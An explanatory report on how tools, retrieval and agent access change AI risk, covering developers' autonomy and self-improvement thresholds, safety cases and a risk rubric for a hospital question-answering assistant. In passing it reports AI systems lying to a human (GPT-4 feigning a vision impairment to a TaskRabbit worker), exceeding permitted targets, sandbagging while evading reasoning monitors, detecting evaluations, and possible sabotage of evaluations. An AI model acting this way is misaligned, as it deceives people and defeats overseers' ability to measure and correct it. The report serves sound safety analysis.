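Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put gains of this kind on a common scale. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing *C*, then give it a tool that raises its score. Without the tool, they would have needed a larger amount, *C*′, to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

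$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much as five times the training.

| Addition | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT's browser | Over 13 on the Reddit questions | About 0.01% |
| Retrieval of similar passages while predicting text | 43 on one collection of texts; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% |
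| An agent that tries out and evaluates many possible actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None |

The agent in the last row needed about 80 times as much computing per problem, but no training. It let GPT-3.5 outperform a GPT-4 that was prompted in the ordinary way. Additions like these cost so little that far more people can make them than can train a leading model.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their estimates are lower bounds drawn from other researchers' results. A figure can also be large because extra training helps little. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT's browser and its selection among several answers helped the smallest model more than a 220-fold increase in training would have. But larger versions of GPT-3 were no better at giving truthful and informative answers to these questions, so even a modest improvement could have produced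 a very large figure.

The measure also fails when a model can't attempt the task at all without the addition. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that planned and ran chemical experiments from a single request, in which GPT-4 could search the web, write code and control a robot that handles liquids. No amount of training would let a model move liquids if it could only output text. Compute-equivalent gain therefore can't measure how far an addition lets a system act, though it can measure how much the addition improves answers.

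In 2023, agents were still weak at many practical tasks. In one set of tests that Davidson and colleagues review, agents could search a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

Tools can still improve the answers of much stronger models. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and the ability to run code. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had found it on such a site.

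Models have also become much better at acting. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a second test of the same ability, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. OpenAI ran both tests without production safeguards. Nakano and colleagues could assume GPT-3 was too weak to break out of its browser, but developers can't safely assume this about GPT-6 Astra.

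A model that can exceed its permissions won't necessarily do so. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test that OpenAI designed, and some models behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

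### Retrieval and refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and retrieval can weaken that training. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models under three conditions: no retrieval, retrieval from Wikipedia and retrieval from the open web. Another language model judged the responses. The table shows how often each model refused requests from XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud.

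| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

Most of the decline in refusals came from adding any retrieval. Only Qwen did clearly worse with the open web than with Wikipedia, and with a different web agent, it refused 82% of the time. In a separate experiment with Llama, a single search that returned one document noticeably lowered refusals. Retrieving more documents made little further difference, and better search results didn't restore refusals.

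The test closest to a retrieval-only product used a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia with embeddings, much as the oral cancer assistant searches its guideline. With retrieval, its refusal rate fell from 97% to 68% on the unsafe prompts, and from 82% to 36% on harmful tasks from another benchmark, SafeArena. Without retrieval, a version of Llama modified to suppress refusals still refused 54% of the SafeArena tasks.

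These figures overstate the harm because a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe. On the unsafe prompts, the Llama agent's average safety score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 out of 5. Web access made no significant difference to Llama's safety scores on 250 harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may have caused part of the decline by making the models treat every request as a job to finish. Adding a reminder to consider safety usually helped, but it seldom restored the original refusal rate.

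They also tested agents with more tools. An agent with web search refused 88% of the unsafe prompts, and one that could also run code, manage files and use email refused 85%. OpenAI's Operator, an agent with broad access to tools, refused 79%. But Operator is a separate product, so something other than its tools may explain its lower refusal rate.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of reading a page from the effect of fetching it. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score depended on how the model received the page:

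- No page: 1.80
- The page's text pasted into the prompt: 2.47
- An instruction to fetch the page and then carry out the harmful request: 2.66
- The page fetched first, with the harmful request only in the next message: 2.44

The share of responses that scored at least 3 rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched the page for the harmful request. The average score rose by 0.86 points in total, and 0.67 points of that increase appeared when the researchers pasted in the page's text. More than three-quarters of the effect therefore required no tools, so a RAG system with a fixed store could have the same problem. The researchers attribute much of the rest to a "commitment bias", in which a model that has started to act on a request becomes less likely to refuse it.

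Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score, to 2.25. Unrelated pages didn't have this effect (1.72). In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and incident reporting. Many of the harmful details in the answers didn't appear on the pages, so Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page activates knowledge already in the model's parameters. If a hospital assistant's generator behaved this way, a guideline on treating overdoses might make it more likely to explain how to cause one.

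The effect was much smaller in most of the closed models tested. Pages that opposed the request raised scores by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.45 in the open models. Two Gemini models had larger increases, of 0.39 and 0.61. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still concludes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

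These refusal experiments measure compliance with harmful requests, not independent action. Nawal and colleagues found that 10 of 11 models chose to use retrieval for at least 5% of the harmful requests without being given a web address, but a person had still supplied the goal. The results show that retrieval can make misuse easier, but provide no evidence that it leads a model to pursue its own goals.

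### From answering to acting

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that giving agents broader access, more sophisticated chains of actions and less human oversight conflicts with safety. Judged by access alone, the additions can be ranked from the smallest step towards action to the largest:

1. **Retrieval from a fixed store** affects only the answer.
2. **Calculators and similar tools** operate other software, but only to get a result back.
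3. **Live search** sends queries to an outside company and lets strangers write text that the system will read.
4. **Opening links** can also reveal private data to any website or trigger a change on a badly designed one.
5. **Running code** is little more than advanced calculation in a sealed environment. With a network connection, the code can send the kinds of request that WebGPT's commands left out.
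6. **Submitting forms, sending messages, making purchases or controlling equipment** lets the system act directly.

ReAct's loop makes other kinds of access more powerful by letting each result guide the next step. It is not on the list because it provides no access by itself. A writable memory can similarly make a system more capable over time without giving it anything new to control.

This ranking doesn't match the gains in test scores. Toolformer's accuracy on arithmetic problems at least doubled with its tools, yet it couldn't change anything outside itself. A command for submitting forms might have added nothing to WebGPT's scores, but it could have let the model edit Wikipedia. Human approval also matters, because if a doctor has to check and approve every order an assistant prepares, preparing an order is still close to giving the doctor an answer.

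Nobody appears to have tested these six steps one at a time on a single current model. The results for Claude Mythos Preview compare the model without tools to the model with search, fetching and code together, so they can't show which addition helped. OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions compared two models rather than two levels of access. Nawal and colleagues kept the model and the page the same, but they measured only compliance.

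A more informative experiment would give one model the same difficult, harmless tasks at each level of access and count how often it did something nobody had authorized. It should include a leading model with a fixed store, since the closest existing test used a Llama model with only three billion parameters.

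## Capability thresholds for autonomy and self-improvement

AI developers have to decide how to release their models without the results of an experiment like that. The leading companies publish capability thresholds in advance, test each new model with extensive access to tools, and strengthen its safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Several of these thresholds concern autonomy and self-improvement. But companies mostly apply them to models, and a retrieval-only assistant is a system built around a model, so a hospital can't simply look up a rating for its assistant.

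### How a threshold works

A threshold connects a threat to a safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, it goes through four steps:

1. The threat is that AI research speeds up so much that new dangers appear faster than the company can find and control them.
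2. The level of ability, which OpenAI calls High, is a model that helps its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.
3. The test is a set of automated tasks. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached the level, and a group of its leaders weighs the results along with other evidence.
4. The required safeguard is a stricter standard of security.

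An extractive system would fail any such test because it can only return code that is already in its store. A RAG system's result depends on its generator and on what the testers connect to it. A hospital assistant that met all four conditions couldn't take most of the tests, which involve running programs and reading the results, although the model inside it might pass them easily.

### Early thresholds

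Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. ASL-1, the lowest, was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for making biological weapons, but whose information wasn't yet useful because it was too unreliable or no better than what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 was for systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities.

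By this standard, an extractive assistant with a store of published guidelines belongs near the bottom because it is a search engine. The comparison with a search engine is less reassuring for a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, since a strong generator can combine two documents to produce a warning or dangerous information that neither contains. The comparison also covers only misuse. A system could provide no more information than a search engine and still be able to act on that information, a risk that only the standard's clause about autonomous abilities would cover.

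Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The testers put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program could start with a little money and an account with a language-model service, then earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up an open-source language model on a new server. OpenAI's technical report describes GPT-4 as ineffective at replicating by itself, although the testers had an early version and did not train it for these tasks.

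In the best-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites, so it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The lie required only text and a reader, which a retrieval-only assistant also has, but reaching the worker required access to a website and an account.

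The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but wouldn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic no longer believed that the abilities it originally had in mind called for ASL-3 protection. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its "model autonomy" category into three parts and kept full tracking only for self-improvement. Both companies had initially feared that a model would escape and copy itself, but came to worry more that one would speed up the development of its successors.

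### The current wording

The table gives the main thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective July 8, 2026), OpenAI's framework, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Developer | Automated AI research | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | People rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge, so that catastrophic sabotage is plausible |
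| OpenAI | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | No threshold, but continuing research on long-range autonomy and on replication |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, or the model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out its undermining human control |

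The doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's policy would more than double a year's gains, because AI progress compounds. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 9² = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other things, such as computing power.

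The July revision made the test narrower. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to half its earlier rate, but AI assistance doubles it, so the overall pace is unchanged even though AI accounts for half of it. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the earlier trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could do a large part of AI research without crossing it.

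OpenAI's framework has no threshold for autonomy alone. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it could cause severe harm in a way that is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that its accounts of how long-range autonomy and replication might cause such harm weren't mature enough. But if a model capable of long-range autonomy also reaches High or Critical in another area, such as cybersecurity, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against the model itself causing severe harm.

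Anthropic's threshold for autonomy is unusual because it depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. The company expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. It may later apply to models used in governments and other high-stakes settings. A hospital assistant that can only read 2,000 guidelines and display text could meet the threshold's requirement for reliance if every doctor consulted it, but it would not meet the requirement for access.

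### The latest ratings

None of the models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family reached High for self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), GPT-6 Astra didn't either, although it reached High for biological and chemical risks and was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI used five tests for self-improvement. The first contained 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. This was meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High ability. In another test, the model wrote efficient low-level code for OpenAI's own chips. In a third, it had to solve data-science competition problems and could check its solutions' scores up to three times.

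The other two tests involved training language models. In one, GPT-6 Astra had a single graphics processor and had to reduce the time needed to train a small model to a given standard. Its score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

with a minimum of zero, so that halving the time would earn 50%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it takes a little over a quarter of the original time. In the last test, GPT-6 Astra had five hours, a processor and internet access to improve a ready-made model by further training. It had to choose the data and the training method itself, and a judge gave it zero if it trained on the test questions.

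GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show it can plan and run training at the scale of a leading model. These tasks test whether a model could contribute to AI research if someone gave it code, processors and time, and none of them resembles anything a retrieval-only assistant does.

Less than eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released publicly at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, stayed below High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz singles out a huge jump in the test of training a small model. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests give a complete picture but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

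The card also describes how a model at this level might cause harm by altering evaluation results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work until it affected a later model. The model might also obtain credentials or copies of model parameters. All of this requires access to a company's research systems. If a hospital built its assistant on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model would keep its High rating but have no such access.

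In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold then in force for fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

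### Criticism of OpenAI's threshold

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), argues that the Critical threshold triggers too late. The threshold is met only after progress has continued at five times the 2024 speed for several months. By the post's estimate, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before then, or seven months at that speed. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace.

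The post also objects that OpenAI assesses itself. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without any outside evaluators. The GPT-6 Astra card describes outside tests of biological abilities by the nonprofit SecureBio and of cyber abilities by the security company Irregular, but none of self-improvement. The post also argues that nobody could measure the threshold reliably, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or specify how many months "several" means. It proposes stopping development when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

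The complaint about timing is valid for the fivefold acceleration, but there are two earlier warnings. A model would also reach Critical if it were a superhuman research agent, however fast progress had been, and High comes before Critical, as GPT-6.2 Astra has shown. However, the framework itself requires only stricter security at High, so much depends on Critical. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it hasn't yet done.

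Anthropic's threshold triggers earlier, but Anthropic promises less when a model crosses it. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that even users backed by a powerful state couldn't cause one with it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, but it does commit to delaying development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they can all make such a case and it can't.

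Some self-assessment is hard to avoid. OpenAI's staff know better than anyone whether a model speeds up their work, and outsiders would need a lot of confidential information to check. But OpenAI would also lose money from a halt, which gives it a reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic also rates its own models, but its policy guarantees more outside scrutiny. It requires an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it decides that a model warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

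### Why a restricted product keeps its model's rating

Developers want to know the most that a model could do if someone misused it or something went wrong. OpenAI therefore tests models at their most capable settings, uses versions that rarely refuse, and gives them the best available scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that adds things a model lacks, such as tools, memory or a loop that lets it continue working. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower limit, because someone may find a better setup later.

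The cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how much scaffolding a test can involve. Experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents to direct. After 29 hours, it had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This attack was on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, but 12 hours later the model had adapted it to the official release. The experts supervised for safety and weren't allowed to contribute ideas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly describes Critical as what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

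The hospital assistant would have none of this. It couldn't attack a browser, but its generator would still be a model rated Critical. Let *a(M, s)* be how well model *M* performs a dangerous task when setup *s* surrounds it. The rating depends on

$$\text{ability}(M) = \max_{s \in S} a(M, s)$$

where *S* contains every setup that somebody might realistically build. The hospital's setup, *s*₀, is only one of these, so *a(M, s*₀*)* can be zero while the maximum is very high. Removing a search tool or a memory from the hospital's product changes *s*₀ and may make that product much safer. It doesn't change the maximum, because everyone else can still build the other setups.

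The same model can power both a restricted retrieval tool and an autonomous agent. On September 29, within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A hospital could use GPT-6 Astra to read a fixed set of guidelines while a business used it to operate an agent around the clock. A rating based only on the hospital's use would not cover the danger the business faced.

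Theft is another reason to rate the model itself, because someone who copied the parameters wouldn't keep the hospital's restrictions and could attach any tools they wanted. Davidson and colleagues found that adding tools is cheap. The risk is greatest for a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, although a thief could download the same model anyway. For a closed model, the supplier's security protects against outcomes that the hospital's settings can't affect.

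The contents of *S* depend somewhat on how a company plans to release a model. OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects people to have, and also tests further training of the model if it plans to release the parameters. In principle, a supplier could build a model for one hospital, delete every other copy and make sure nobody could alter the product. *S* would then shrink to *s*₀, and the restrictions could lower the rating. But no supplier of a general-purpose model can offer this, because it sells the same model to other customers.

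Giving a deployed system new features or access can be a reason to reassess it. OpenAI's framework covers significant new features and other major changes to how the company deploys an existing model, if its earlier reports no longer apply as a result. Similarly, a hospital that gives its assistant web access or the ability to place orders should reconsider its safety case, even though the model's parameters and rating haven't changed.

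A system's restrictions affect which safeguards a company decides it needs. For a model that might cause harm by itself, OpenAI lists several claims that could support a release. One of them, "System Architecture", is that the model can't cause the harm because the system doesn't give it the necessary outputs or let it persist for long enough. This is close to the third and fourth conditions for a retrieval-only system. OpenAI also varies its monitoring by system. For GPT-6 Astra, it added a monitor that checks for signs of misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools, and can pause the work. It doesn't apply this monitor in an older developer interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time, even though the model's rating is the same there.

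### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability arguments, that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, from control arguments, that it couldn't do so given the measures around it. OpenAI's list includes an inability argument, "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which concerns the model itself, and a control argument, "System Architecture", which concerns the model's surroundings.

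People often defend a retrieval-only assistant by saying that it can only answer questions. If the assistant uses a strong generator, this is an argument from control, and it holds only as long as the controls do. An argument from inability would require the model to fail even when given tools.

If the generator is small enough, the hospital might be able to show that the model can't cause a particular harm. It would first have to specify the harm, such as an attack on the hospital's network that nobody requested. It would then list the steps the attack requires, choose tasks that test the hardest ones, and give the model good tools and many attempts. If the model failed at tasks much easier than the real attack, the hospital could reasonably conclude that the model couldn't carry out the attack. Anthropic accepts that the safety case for a model near its sabotage threshold may at first be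 fairly simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

An argument from inability would fail for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has already shown that the model can break into well-protected software. The hospital would instead have to argue from control, by showing that every route from the model to the harm is blocked.

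Self-improvement is the easiest risk to rule out. An auditor can check that the store is read-only, that the supplier keeps the model version fixed, and that nothing carries over between questions. If all three conditions hold, the proof that performance can't rise applies to GPT-6 Astra as much as to the smallest model.

Direct action is harder to rule out completely, because other software has to interpret the answer's formatting before displaying it, and that software may have flaws. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software that runs code, reads files or filters network traffic, similar to what the company uses internally. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, including 5 of the 14 programs that interpret files, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one target. In these tests, the model had the software's source code and a place to practice. A hospital assistant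 would have to find a flaw in a program it had never seen, with no way to learn whether an earlier attempt had worked. An attack is therefore very unlikely, but the hospital could rule one out with much more confidence by displaying answers as plain text, with no active links or images.

Persuasion is the route that the four conditions don't block. OpenAI's ratings don't cover it, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. It argued that the category didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It still studies persuasion and prohibits some uses, such as political manipulation, under other policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The hospital would need its own evidence, for example from an experiment in which doctors receive subtly slanted answers and researchers record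 how often the doctors check the cited passage and reject the advice.

The case would also need to explain why the tests are credible. A model could look incapable because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model was able to avoid detection by monitors that read its reasoning. Because OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. It does make a poor score weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. Only a successful attack is conclusive, because a failed one may have several explanations.

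A model can distort capability tests by pretending to be less capable, but this doesn't affect evidence about the system's architecture. An engineer can check for a web connection, for example, without asking the model anything. A hospital that uses a leading model should therefore base its safety case mainly on restrictions on the system, and use tests of the model to decide how strong those restrictions may need to be.

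### Expert views on loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* reviewed the literature and found no agreed level of ability at which loss of control becomes a serious danger. Definitions of loss of control also differ in how severe the outcome must be and how soon it might happen. The playbook therefore proposes three degrees, based on how much harm occurs and how hard it is to end. A "deviation" is limited enough for people to deal with. "Bounded" loss of control is far more serious but could still be ended, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

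Without an agreed threshold, the playbook focuses on deployment context, affordances and permissions. For the hospital assistant, the context is a clinic where a doctor makes each decision. Its affordances are reading passages and displaying text. Its permissions are what the hospital's rules allow, such as access to guidelines but not to patient records. A hospital can quickly document all three without settling how intelligent the model is.

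Developers' thresholds and the playbook's approach are both needed. Restrictions are useful only if they hold, and a model that can break into well-protected software may test them in ways that a weaker model wouldn't. A hospital can use ratings such as Critical to judge how strong its barriers should be, but not to find out whether the assistant has any barriers. Two hospitals could install the same model with very different results if only one of them connected it to the pharmacy.

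Expert judgments about the models have become less reassuring. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), an early systematic assessment by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compared the characteristics that earlier theorists thought an AI would need to take over the world with those observed in the language models of the time. The models seemed to fall well short. Baum thought later models might too, if deep learning had fundamental limits, but experts disagreed about whether it did, and the models had already surprised their makers. He recommended watching for changes in these characteristics and taking more aggressive measures only if warning signs appeared.

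By that advice, the developers' ratings are a reason to reassess the risk. Baum assessed models from the GPT-4 period, and GPT-4 had failed the simple replication tasks of 2023. OpenAI now has a model that can attack hardened systems without guidance and another that gives its researchers substantial help with AI research. Neither rating shows that a model would try to take over, and a takeover would require much more than these abilities. But the argument that language models lack the relevant skills is now much weaker.

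The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the broadest recent statement of expert opinion. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as operating autonomously. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve urgent attention because the harm could be so extreme. The report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

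That assessment predates GPT-6 Astra by about seven months, and its warning about tests has become more relevant since. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz suspects that its weak results on some biological tests reflect sandbagging, though this has not been proven. If he is right, some ratings are too low, and a hospital that used them to show that its generator was harmless would be relying on the part of its safety case that the model could influence.

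## Risk classifications of question-answering assistants

Developers' thresholds apply to models, so a hospital that wants a rating for its whole assistant needs a different framework. Several groups have published frameworks for organizations that build or deploy AI agents. A risk officer records what a system can access, what it remembers and who approves its actions, then uses the framework to find the system's risk level and matching controls. One of these frameworks rates assistants that answer questions from documents.

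### The TrustX scoring rules

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a rubric with twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk).

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organization |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
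| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems |
| Blast radius (how widely a failure could do harm) | One user or a small group | The whole organization or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | People can undo everything | Effects are permanent or cascade |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of other agents |
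| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing | Combines data across sessions |
| Data egress (ways for data to leave) | Tightly limited | Several tools or outside channels |

The highest single score sets the tier:

$$\text{tier} = \max(d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_{12})$$

The rater also picks one of five autonomy levels. Level 5, at which the user can only watch, puts a system in the high tier regardless of its scores, and levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline system from low to medium. Liu and colleagues also treat an average score of 1.5 or more as medium risk, but this never changes the result, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

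The classification uses a system's highest score because an average can hide a serious problem. A system with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17. However, a single 3 could discourage useful products. The paper mentions software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. The paper argues that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. The high tier also mixes very different dangers, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. Sensitive data alone puts a system in the same tier as a robot that can injure people.

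Low-risk systems need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk systems also need controls such as a kill switch, and high-risk ones may need outside validation and board approval.

### A knowledge assistant and its variants

Liu and colleagues use the term "knowledge assistant" for systems that retrieve and summarize information, such as a RAG chatbot that searches a company's internal documents. They rate this type medium risk, with a total score of 14 and an average of 1.17 across twelve dimensions. It scores 2 on persistence because it remembers the current session, 2 on data sensitivity because it may read confidential documents, and 1 on the other ten dimensions.

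Only persistence has much to do with self-improvement, and data sensitivity is mainly about privacy. Either score of 2 would have been enough for a medium rating. The table applies the rubric to some variants of the typical assistant, changing only the scores shown. Liu and colleagues rated the typical assistant, and the other ratings follow from their rules.

| Assistant | Scores above 1 | Total | Average | Tier |
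|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, public documents | None | 12 | 1.00 | Low |
| Typical knowledge assistant | Persistence 2, data sensitivity 2 | 14 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Typical, with long-term memory | Persistence 3, data sensitivity 2 | 15 | 1.25 | High |
| Typical, with authority to execute transactions | Action authority 3, persistence 2, data sensitivity 2 | 16 | 1.33 | High |
| No memory, regulated data | Data sensitivity 3 | 14 | 1.17 | High |
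| No memory, public documents, live web search | System reach 3, data egress 3 | 16 | 1.33 | High |

The assistant in the first row comes closest to a retrieval-only system. Adding memory, live search or the ability to act raises its classification, which fits the four conditions. Adding regulated data also raises it, even though this gives the system no new way to learn or act. The fifth assistant has the same total as the typical one but is in a higher tier.

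Persistence is also a crude measure of self-improvement. An assistant that remembers each doctor's preferred language for years scores 3, the same as one that stores lessons and gets better at its job. No dimension covers changes to the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues admit that their framework assesses a system only at one point in time, and they recommend a new assessment whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

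The hospital assistant might not be rated low risk even if it met all four conditions. If every doctor relied on it, a strict rater could give it a 3 for blast radius, which would make it high risk. Liu and colleagues give knowledge assistants a 1 on this dimension, although their examples include chatbots that answer customers' questions, and public-facing systems score a 3 under their rubric.

The most important omission is the model's ability. A hospital that replaced a small open-weight generator with GPT-6 Astra and changed nothing else would get the same twelve scores. That is reasonable for the risk of direct action, but not for the risks of persuasion or dangerous answers, which depend on the generator.

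### "Minimal agency" without action

The framework also includes a test of whether a system is an agent, taken from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues. To have "minimal agency", a system must have a goal, perceive its environment and be able to affect it. A full "agentic system" also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point.

The original test requires a system to act, so a knowledge assistant that can't act would fail it. Liu and colleagues waive this requirement for knowledge assistants because they don't act on their environment, so these systems need only a goal and perception to pass. This lets one questionnaire cover every type of system, but it drops the requirement that matters most for autonomous risk. A rating of "minimal agency" is therefore not evidence that an assistant can do anything except answer questions. The rating also doesn't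 affect the risk tier.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, requires agents to act on their environment and adjust to what happens, so it explicitly excludes static retrieval systems.

### Singapore's treatment of search

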